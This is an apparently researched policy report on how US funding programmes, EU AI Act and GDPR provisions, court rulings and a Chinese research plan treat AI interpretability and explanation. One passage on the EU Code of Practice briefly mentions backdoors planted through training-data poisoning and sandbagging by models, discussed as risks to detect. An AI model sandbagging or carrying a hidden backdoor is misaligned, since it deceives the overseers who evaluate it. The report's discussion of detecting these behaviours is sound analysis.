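The only research institutions that can lead or join a team are US universities and military academies. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot join. Teams may include companies and consultants if Riverside Research approves. The lead researcher must spend at least 20 per cent of her time on the project. She and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers, such as those on skilled-worker visas, may join but need approval before the pitch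 phase. Even permanent residents must file extra forms and identity documents. Since many AI researchers at American universities come from abroad, these rules may prevent some well-qualified researchers from leading teams.

Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle. If it sends more, Riverside Research considers only the first valid one. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness therefore has to choose between them. The forum had 129 member institutions by late August 2026, so they could submit at most 129 abstracts per cycle, an average of fewer than nine per challenge. The rule gives smaller universities a better chance, but the council may never see the second-best idea from a leading laboratory. Unsuccessful universities can apply again, and GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

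The results should be open, since teams normally release their fundamental research under a permissive licence that lets anyone reuse it. An AI company can therefore adopt a method without negotiating with the university, which fits DARPA's hope that industry will take up the research. Foreign governments can use the method too, but unlike a new weapon, a better way to find faults in a model may still be useful to the country that funded it after everyone else has it.

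Access to models could be a greater obstacle. DARPA promises researchers frontier-scale computing and models, which they reach through cloud services in the first cycle. Applicants estimate how much computing or how many "model credits" they need. Credits usually pay only for a model's answers, which are enough for black-box analysis but not for causal work. Unless the companies grant deeper access, teams working on the causal challenge may have to use models whose weights are public. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the White House supports open-weight models partly because academic researchers often depend on them.

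### What $40 million buys

In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and the university's overheads. That is within the yearly range that DARPA offered the XAI teams, but XAI ran for four years and an AI Forge award lasts one. A year is short for basic research, since the team has to hire people, set up experiments and produce something to demonstrate, while DARPA revises the list of challenges every six months. The schedule favours groups that already have a promising method and need money to scale it up.

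The only published figure for the whole AI Forge programme is $40 million. It comes from an October 2026 announcement by the Department of War, as the administration now calls the defence department, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The announcement describes an agreement between the department and NSF to work together on science, and lists AI Forge among their first areas of joint interest. It does not say what period the money covers or how much each agency will pay, though it does give the budget years for the department's $200 million for another project, a network of remotely operated laboratories.

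If all of the $40 million went to awards at the first-cycle cap, it would pay for

40 / 1.5 = 26.7

or 26 full projects. An equal split among interpretability, control and robustness would give interpretability eight or nine projects, fewer than two for each of its five challenges. Smaller awards would allow more projects, while administrative costs would leave less for research.

Computing is the largest unknown. Applicants list it separately from the $1.5 million, and there is no fixed limit on what they can request. If the $40 million also has to cover an average of c million dollars of computing for each project, the number of projects falls to

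40 / (1.5 + c)

With $500,000 of computing each, that is 20 projects. If AI companies donate the computing, the number stays at 26.

An equal third of the $40 million budget would be about $13.3 million. DARPA's XAI budget for fiscal year 2018 was $17.4 million, unadjusted for inflation. So if the $40 million covers several years, the government is spending less each year on this priority than it spent on explainable AI before large language models became common. If the $40 million is an annual budget, the two amounts are closer. Either way, the government has not yet budgeted an unusually large amount for this research, although the White House argues that lives may depend on it.

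The government does not appear to have announced any awards. GovSignals listed no active projects or published results in late August, and DARPA's programme page listed no winners in October. The first call seems to have closed by late August, since GovSignals listed no open challenges and used the past tense for the first cycle's budget cap.

### Where NSF places the work

NSF presents AI Forge as a national-security programme. Its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships announced AI Forge in June. In the announcement, the directorate's head, Erwin Gianchandani, said the programme would advance AI capabilities for the benefit of national security and "ultimately, all Americans". He did not describe the work as safety research or trustworthy AI, although NSF had used the term "trustworthy AI" for the research institute it announced in 2023.

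NSF has since retitled its main AI page *Super Intelligence*, a term taken from the September 2026 executive order on agencies' wording. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but NSF now uses the two-word form for everything it has funded in AI since the early 1960s.

The page's menu groups NSF's support by type (research institutes, a shared computing resource and workforce development) rather than by research problem, so an interpretability project could come under any of them. NSF says it invests a total of more than $700 million a year. AI Forge's $40 million would be less than 6 per cent of that even if it all came from NSF in a single year. Despite the change of title, the page's link for finding "super intelligence" funding still searches for "artificial intelligence".

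## What EU law requires of those who build AI systems and models

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market. Unlike AI Forge, which pays universities to study models but does not require AI companies to act on the results, the Act does not fund such research. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The duties most closely related to interpretability apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, and take effect no earlier than December 2027.

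### What the user of a high-risk system must be able to do

Under Article 13, a provider must design and develop a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, such as the employers or banks that use it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the system should be transparent enough for the provider and deployer to meet their other duties under the Act. A rejected applicant who wants an explanation has to rely on Article 86 or data-protection law instead.

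The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, anything foreseeable that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and include information that helps deployers interpret that output. These last two requirements apply only "where applicable", so they do not by themselves oblige a provider to add an explanation feature.

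The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver an AI system in a form that lets the overseers assigned by the deployer understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something to take into account.

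Neither article defines "interpret". In the sense that NIST adopted from Broniatowski, a recruiter interprets a score of 80 if she knows what it means for her decision, which she can do without knowing anything about the network. If interpreting the score means knowing why this applicant got 80, the provider needs some method of explanation. Article 14 also uses the word "correctly", and under this second meaning an overseer who believes a false explanation has not interpreted the output correctly.

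The duties in Article 14 can conflict. Explanations that a provider adds to help overseers interpret the output might also worsen their automation bias, as happened in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The provider would have to test the tool on people to find out whether the explanations have this effect.

### The technical file

Besides the instructions for deployers, the provider writes a longer technical file for the authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's contents, which include the system's architecture, where its training data came from and how people labelled it, the computing resources used, the test methods, and signed and dated test reports. The file must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output.

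The entry closest to the model's workings requires the provider to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what it designed the system to optimise, and the relevance of "the different parameters". The last phrase makes more sense if it refers to the main factors and settings that the designers chose. Engineers often use "parameters" to mean a network's weights, but nobody could describe the relevance of each of a billion weights.

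Most of the technical documentation required by Annex IV of the AI Act records what the developers intended and did. A network can learn something else, as when image models identified fish partly by the anglers' fingers. In such a case, an accurate description of the intended logic would still mislead an inspector. The test reports might reveal the problem, particularly since Annex IV requires measures of potentially discriminatory effects and of accuracy for specific groups. But the annex does not require a provider to examine activations or identify which internal parts cause a behaviour.

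The annex requires the provider to record in the file any trade-offs it made when choosing technical solutions to meet the high-risk requirements. A company that chose an opaque network over an interpretable model because the network was more accurate would have to record that trade-off. This may be the annex's most useful contribution to interpretability, since it makes the provider compare the two models and record reasons that an inspector can question.

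### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 also concerns transparency, but in the narrower sense of disclosure. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, according to the text reproduced in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The European Commission explains that deployers must tell people about deepfakes and about tools that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

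A company can do much of what Article 50 requires with a line of text or a label. If an employer uses a chatbot for first interviews, an applicant who reads the notice "You are talking to an AI system" learns something important, but not how the chatbot judges her answers. Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so a chatbot that scores applicants may be subject to all the duties described so far.

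### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that gives each job applicant a score out of 100 and ranks them for a recruiter. The National Law Review notes that the Act lists employment as a high-risk use. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider must supply a system that a recruiter can oversee, provide instructions for it, and prepare the technical file.

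Say the score comes from a neural network and estimates the rating that an experienced interviewer would give. In tests, its errors had a standard deviation of 6 points. Anna scores 71 and Ben 68, so Anna ranks higher. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the recruiter knows nothing else about the two, the chance that Anna would really get the better rating is

P = Φ(gap / (6√2)) = Φ(3 / 8.5) ≈ 0.64

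where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. With a gap of 15 points the chance would be about 0.96. Plain instructions can tell the recruiter that a gap of 3 points means little and a gap of 15 means a lot. If the errors are larger for people returning from a career break, the instructions should normally say so too, because Article 13 covers performance on specific groups "when appropriate".

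These instructions help the recruiter use the score but don't explain why an applicant received it. The provider could add feature scores from a tool such as SHAP. Starting from an average applicant's 50 points, the screen might show +12 for experience, +14 for a certificate and −5 for a gap in employment, for a total of 71. The recruiter might see that the gap was parental leave and decide to disregard it. But the recruiter cannot tell whether these are the real reasons for the score. Feature scores also don't show the size of the error, so they could not replace the instructions.

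A simple model would make the reasons for a score easiest to check. It might award 4 points for each year of relevant experience, up to ten years, plus fixed amounts for certificates, so the recruiter could recalculate any score by hand. The model might predict interview ratings less accurately, and its rules could still be unfair, for example if it deducted points for career breaks. The provider would still have to test and document it.

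The wording of the two articles suggests that good instructions could be enough if the recruiter reads every application and uses the score as a second opinion. Relying on instructions alone would be harder to defend if she uses the ranking to decide which applications to read. If she opens only the top 20 of 400, she can overrule the software on those 20 but never sees the other 380. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the provider would then have more reason to add feature scores or show her a sample of low-ranked applications. Neither article appears to require the provider to use the simple model.

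If the provider built the tool on another company's language model, it may not be able to explain the score without that company's help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule might help a provider get internal access to a model, but it leaves the two companies to negotiate how much access is necessary.

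When one company changes another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes to that company and give it targeted technical access, including for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and cautious developers have good reason to do so.

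The amendments also affect research into bias. To train a probe that detects whether a network represents applicants' ethnic origin, researchers need examples labelled by ethnic origin, and data-protection law restricts the use of such data. Providers may now use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must keep it secure and delete it afterwards. The permission could support white-box work, but providers can also use the data to compare average scores between groups without examining the model's internals.

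### Explainable models or good documentation

Article 13 can be read as requiring explainable models or only good documentation, depending mostly on how much weight the reader gives its first paragraph. That paragraph covers how the provider designs and develops the system, and a separate paragraph covers the instructions. If well-written instructions satisfied both, the first paragraph would add very little. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output, which seems to assume that the provider has built some. On this reading, a company breaks the law if it sells an opaque model with no means of explaining its outputs, even if the instructions are good.

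Defenders of the documentation reading can point out that the system must be only "sufficiently" transparent, to an "appropriate" degree, and that the items on explanation apply only "where applicable". If the legislators had wanted to ban opaque models from hiring or lending, they would probably have said so plainly. The transparency is also meant to help companies meet their other duties, and a bank can monitor a model's error rate or override its decisions without knowing how the network reached them.

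The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, treats explainability techniques as contributing to the transparent operation that the first paragraph requires, and as a direct source of the information on explaining outputs. It presents them as practices that can help a provider comply, but does not claim that a provider needs them to comply.

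The documentation reading fits the text of Article 13 better, though some tools will need more than a manual. The article requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, so a provider may use an opaque model but must make its output usable. A provider whose manual leaves recruiters confused has not met that requirement. Neither reading provides a measure of success. Article 13 does not demand full explainability, but the word "sufficiently" does not specify the tolerable error that *The Limits of AI Explainability* argues such rules need.

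### The missing standards

The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. A standard for Article 13 could specify, for instance, whether the provider of the ranking tool must test its explanations on recruiters and how many recruiters have to understand the score.

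By July 2026 the standards were late. In the amending regulation, the European Union gives this delay as a reason why compliance was more burdensome than expected. It adds that common specifications and alternative guidance, which might have filled the gap, were also late, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The standards therefore affected when the interpretability duties apply more than what they require.

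A provider that prepares before a standard arrives has to decide for itself what counts as sufficient transparency. Annex IV then requires it to describe in detail the solutions it chose in place of a standard. An inspector may later disagree with the choice, so a careful company might add feature scores just because they visibly show effort. That would be a bad result if the scores misled recruiters.

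The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include both interpretability articles. The 2026 amendments add a request for standards that would help companies comply with the Act and product-safety law together. Smaller companies may submit the technical file on a simplified form, which the Commission must design. The form may determine how much a small provider writes about its model's logic.

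### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever their customers use them for. Article 53 applies to all of these companies, and Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. To help companies comply, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. The European Commission says the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security to Article 55.

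Transparency in the first of these chapters means disclosure, mainly through a Model Documentation Form on which a company records the information that the Act requires. As with Annex IV, a developer can describe a model on the form without having studied why the model produces its outputs.

Interpretability is more relevant to the safety chapter, because the chapter's purpose is to find and reduce severe risks before a model reaches the market. The chairs who led the drafting, including LawZero founder Yoshua Bengio, said they had assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, hosts their statement on its website about the Act.

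Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure with four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for them.
2. It analyses each risk, partly by running model evaluations.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it has set in advance.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

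A company must complete the procedure at least once before it puts the model on the market. It also runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, such as stages of training, and monitors the model after release. It describes its methods in a framework, gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

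The chapter requires evaluations but describes them broadly, as a range of methods for assessing systemic risk. Its preamble and its commitments on the framework and on identifying risks do not mention interpretability. The chapter does suggest that companies gathering background information on a risk may review training data for signs of poisoning, which is one way an attacker plants a backdoor. Interpretability researchers also study backdoors, but they use probes to look for the effects of poisoning in a model's activations.

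The safeguards that the Code suggests for unacceptable risks include "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the Code. The other examples are filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages, and a company could choose either instead. Reading a chain of thought is also a black-box method, so it would not require the company to examine the model's internals.

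### Why the Code does not prescribe a method

A legal duty to inspect a model's internals would have been difficult to write in 2025. A crash-test rule can specify the speed and the wall, but nobody had an equivalent for language models. If a rule had simply required a deception probe, a company could have complied by training a bad one. Even a better probe might not have been reliable, as AISI's auditing game showed later that year.

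Companies left to choose their own methods may neglect expensive ones. The Code partly addresses this problem. Samwald and colleagues expect that signatories will often need "at least the state of the art" in managing risk. If researchers showed that a white-box method detects sandbagging better than any behavioural test, a company that ignored it would have trouble claiming to meet that standard. Interpretability could thus become a practical requirement without any change to the Code.

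The remedy is only partial because a method has to exist before it can become the state of the art, and the Code does not fund the development of new methods. Its preamble encourages companies to advance the field, and it recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. That gives a company some reason to develop an efficient probe, but less reason to fund research into the causes of a model's behaviour, since that research might not produce a usable safeguard for years.

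The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Signing it does not create a presumption that a company complies, and Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, but it did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14 or Annex IV. In October 2026 the Commission's online copy of the Act was still the 27 July version.

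| Rule | Applies from | Special cases |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50, on disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their content |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same exemption, and the Commission may limit duties that product law already covers |
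| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | No exemption for an unchanged design |

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If the provider of the ranking tool launches it in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling that version to private employers without meeting Article 13. A rival that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the first sale. The amending regulation confirms that the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. The exemption therefore rewards a company for keeping an old model that nobody can explain. This advantage may not last, because software companies update their products often and a newly trained network could well count as a significant change.

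The interpretability duties may also shrink for AI in regulated products. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can then limit several of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028.

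### What the authorities can demand

The Act's general application date, 2 August 2026, did not change. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, written in 2025, lists that date as the start of the Commission's powers to request information about general-purpose models, access them and order recalls. The methods the Commission can use will depend on the kind of access it gets. White-box methods would require the model's weights or help from the company's engineers.

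The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, further powers over some AI systems. It alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others. For example, the AI Office would supervise a ranking tool that a large AI developer sold and had built on its own language model, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if a small company built it on somebody else's model.

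In cases it handles itself, the AI Office can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" its systems. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and it can appoint independent experts to help. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation or inspection, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with worldwide sales of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, the penalty could reach €500,000 a day.

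The power to order explanations is the strongest means these rules provide of promoting interpretability, but a company can explain only what it knows. If its engineers have never investigated why the ranking tool marks down career breaks, they can truthfully describe the training data and test results to an inspector without explaining the cause. The inspector could then bring in experts to study the system. Whether they found the cause would depend on their access to it and on methods that companies, AISI and universities are still developing.

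## The explanation EU law owes to a person affected by a decision

The AI Office can send inspectors and appoint experts to find out how a system works. A person refused a loan, job or benefit by the system has no such powers, and she mostly needs to know whether she has grounds to object. She has a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU, and under Article 86 of the AI Act. The leading ruling on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a refused phone contract.

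### Who may ask, and about which decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain safeguards.

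Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what an organisation does with their data. Under paragraph 1(h), a person subject to an automated decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and expected consequences. The person requests this from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

The AI Act covers different decisions. The table uses the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

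| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | The person whose data the organisation processed | The person affected, if she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Of whom? | The controller | The deployer |
| About which decisions? | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those with such effects that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in a listed use, except critical infrastructure |
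| What must she receive? | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Suppose a recruiter uses a tool that ranks 400 applicants. If she reads every application and treats the score as a second opinion, she makes the decision herself, so a rejected applicant probably has no claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, though he could still use Article 86 of the AI Act. If she opens only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 380, and they have a good argument that Article 15(1)(h) applies.

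Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, an academic research programme, published an analysis arguing that the article's practical impact may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. Article 86 also covers only AI systems, and a fixed formula analysts wrote by hand may not meet the Act's definition of one. The GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data.

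It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the sections that the 2026 amendments postponed, and Article 86 is not in them, so read literally it already applies. A deployer could argue that it does not, because no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply.

### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

No article of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the new law would in effect create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished a general account of how a system works, which a company can give before any decision,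 from the reasons for a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards. In their view, the GDPR required only the general account.

Wachter and her colleagues had good evidence in the text. The preamble mentions "an explanation of the decision", but a preamble can only help interpret the articles, not create a duty by itself. Article 22 lists the safeguards, and explanation is not among them. The European Parliament had proposed an article that included it, but the legislators left it out of the final version. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to describe the "logic involved" around the time they obtain the data, when there is usually no decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues read it as equally general.

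Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person can use it to exercise her rights. One of those rights is to contest the decision, which is hard without knowing the reasons for it. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system in general and explaining a particular decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same data, a complete account of how it works, together with her data, also explains her result.

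That last argument works well for a scorecard with five factors. It is much weaker for a neural network, because a complete list of a billion weights determines the result without giving anyone a reason for it. The argument from purpose, which the CJEU later adopted, does not have this weakness.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU first had to settle whom a refused borrower can ask for an explanation. A lender had refused credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that the consumer asked for information about the logic of the procedure and for the erasure of data. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

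The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise the person could be left unprotected, because the agency could claim that it made no decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that credit agencies therefore have to comply with Article 22 themselves. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling did not determine how much they must disclose.

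In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the amendment would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the change was missing from a draft compromise among member states. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two agree on a text, the existing article applies.

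### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria whom the Court calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

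D&B told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score showing that her credit was very good. This information did not explain the refusal, and even suggested that the phone company should have accepted her. D&B argued in court that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. It lost in 2019, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that D&B had already done enough.

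CK challenged the council's decision, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. His list was long:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to supply scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

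The CJEU answered that Article 15(1)(h) gives CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. D&B must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how D&B used them. Complex calculations do not excuse a company from this duty. D&B must also explain why the real result differed from the one it had told her.

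The judges gave more weight to the law's purpose than Wachter and her colleagues had. They reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They used the preamble to interpret Article 15 rather than to create duties, so they did not need to reject the point that a preamble is not legally binding.

Under the ruling, neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is a sufficient explanation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough for CK to use. The expert's list contains much of what a statistician would need to reproduce her score, but D&B could give her everything on it without explaining the refusal. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

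### What happens to trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide this in advance for every case. If D&B believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs CK's interests against those of D&B and the other people and decides how much she may see.

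As a result, a person may receive only part of the information, but the preamble warns against refusing to give them any. The other customers' scores that the expert wanted could go to a judge but not to CK, who might then have to trust the judge's check. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation's accuracy herself, and the CJEU's answer does not require this.

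### Which interpretability methods would help her

Suppose researchers trace the refusal of an application through a neural network and prove, by switching components off, that 40 internal features lowered the applicant's score. Their account could be faithful to the network and still fail the legal test. If each feature mixes income with age and address, the applicant cannot tell which of her data mattered, and a 60-page description of the circuit is no more concise than the formula. The researchers would have to translate their finding into something like "your address lowered your score".

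A counterfactual explanation, which names a change in her data that would have changed the result, avoids most of this work. It is the kind of statement the CJEU suggested. Two of the scholars who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, Wachter and Mittelstadt, proposed this method with Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Software looks for altered data x′ that minimises

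λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the score the person needed, and d is the distance between her real data x and the altered data. Increasing λ forces the search to reach the needed score, while d keeps the change small. Some versions of the search run faster by using the network's internals, but the method does not require access to them.

For example, a lender might start at 20 points, add 1 for every €100 of monthly income and 2 for every year at the same address, and deduct 10 for living in a certain district. It accepts anyone with 40 points. An applicant who earns €1,800 and has lived in that district for three years gets

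20 + 18 + 6 − 10 = 34

She would have succeeded with an income of €2,400, with three more years at her address, or with a home in another district. The lender might truthfully tell her only about income, and she would then never learn about the district, which may be her best ground for complaint. A counterfactual can therefore help to meet the legal test but may not meet it alone. The CJEU also requires that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used.

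Choosing the smallest change does not solve the problem, because someone has to decide how to compare euros with years. Suppose the software divides each change by a typical difference between applicants. If applicants typically differ by €600 in income and four years at an address, a €600 change in income has a distance of 600/600 = 1 and a three-year change at an address has a distance of 3/4 = 0.75, so the software reports the address. If incomes typically differ by €1,000, the distance for income falls to 0.6 and the software reports income instead.

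Counterfactuals also reveal part of the formula. From the first two statements, the applicant can work out that the lender gives a year at the same address the same weight as €200 of monthly income. That is far less than the whole formula, but a company could still ask an authority or court to treat it as a secret.

A counterfactual can give an applicant reason to contest a decision even when she cannot change the facts it cites. If D&B told CK that it would have rated her creditworthy had she been ten years older or a man, she could not change either fact, but she would have a strong reason to contest the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must also enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

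The company must run the counterfactual on the model that made the decision. D&B could have calculated a counterfactual that was correct for the equal weighting it described to CK, but that weighting did not produce her refusal. LIME carries a similar risk because its simplified model did not make the decision either. SHAP's feature scores could help show an applicant how much each item counted, if put into plain words.

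An authority or court can check a counterfactual about income by changing the figure in the applicant's file and running the model again, without examining its internals. This check is less reliable for sex or ethnic origin. A network may infer a person's sex from her job history, so changing the entry for sex could leave the score the same, and the company could truthfully report that the entry made no difference. A probe could show whether the network's activations contain information about sex, and researchers could then alter that signal to see whether the score changes. A court might need the whole analysis to verify the result, though the applicant would need only a one-sentence summary.

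## How China, South Korea and joint international reports classify interpretability

The labels of defence capability, trustworthiness, safety and security research, and compliance come from American, British and European documents, so they may only reflect how those governments divide up their work. South Korea's research and law fit these labels fairly well, but China's largest public programme on explainable AI does not, because much of it is closer to basic science.

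### China's research plan

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, runs a "major research plan" on explainable and generalisable AI that was inviting applications by 2022. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has translated a later call, NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). The translator notes that the Chinese term in the title can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", and chose "explainable". NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) uses "interpretable". The Chinese term therefore does not make the distinction that NIST draws between the two words.

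NSFC starts from three weaknesses of deep learning: it is not robust, it is hard to explain and it depends heavily on data. The foundation wants researchers to work on three problems:

1. Why deep learning works, including mathematical theories of what a network can represent, how well it will handle new data and whether its training will settle on a solution.
2. New methods that combine rules with learning and are accurate, explainable and usable across many tasks without large amounts of labelled data.
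3. Uses of these methods in science.

The second aim was the most prominent in the early years. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, the guide for 2022 applicants, called for one set of methods for speech, images and video that would end the "black-box" state of deep learning. An earlier call, NSFC's *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索*, treated explainability as a question for complexity science. Applicants had to study how the parts of a complex system interact at different scales and connect the work to national needs such as cleaner use of coal and oil.

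The guides also justify the spending as support for China's leading position in international competition over science and technology. The White House has a similar ambition in its AI Action Plan, but that plan connects interpretability to military use, while NSFC's guides for 2025 and 2026 do not mention soldiers, analysts or weapons.

### What the foundation pays for

The 2026 call is NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026). The table compares its funding plan with the previous year's. Each total is the number of projects multiplied by the amount per project.

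| Type of project | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory ("cultivation") | About 15, at about 400,000 yuan each | None |
| Key support | About 6, at about 3 million yuan each | About 5, at about 2 million yuan each |
| Integration | About 3, at 8 to 12 million yuan each | About 4, at 3 to 5 million yuan each |
| Total direct costs | 48 to 60 million yuan | 22 to 30 million yuan |

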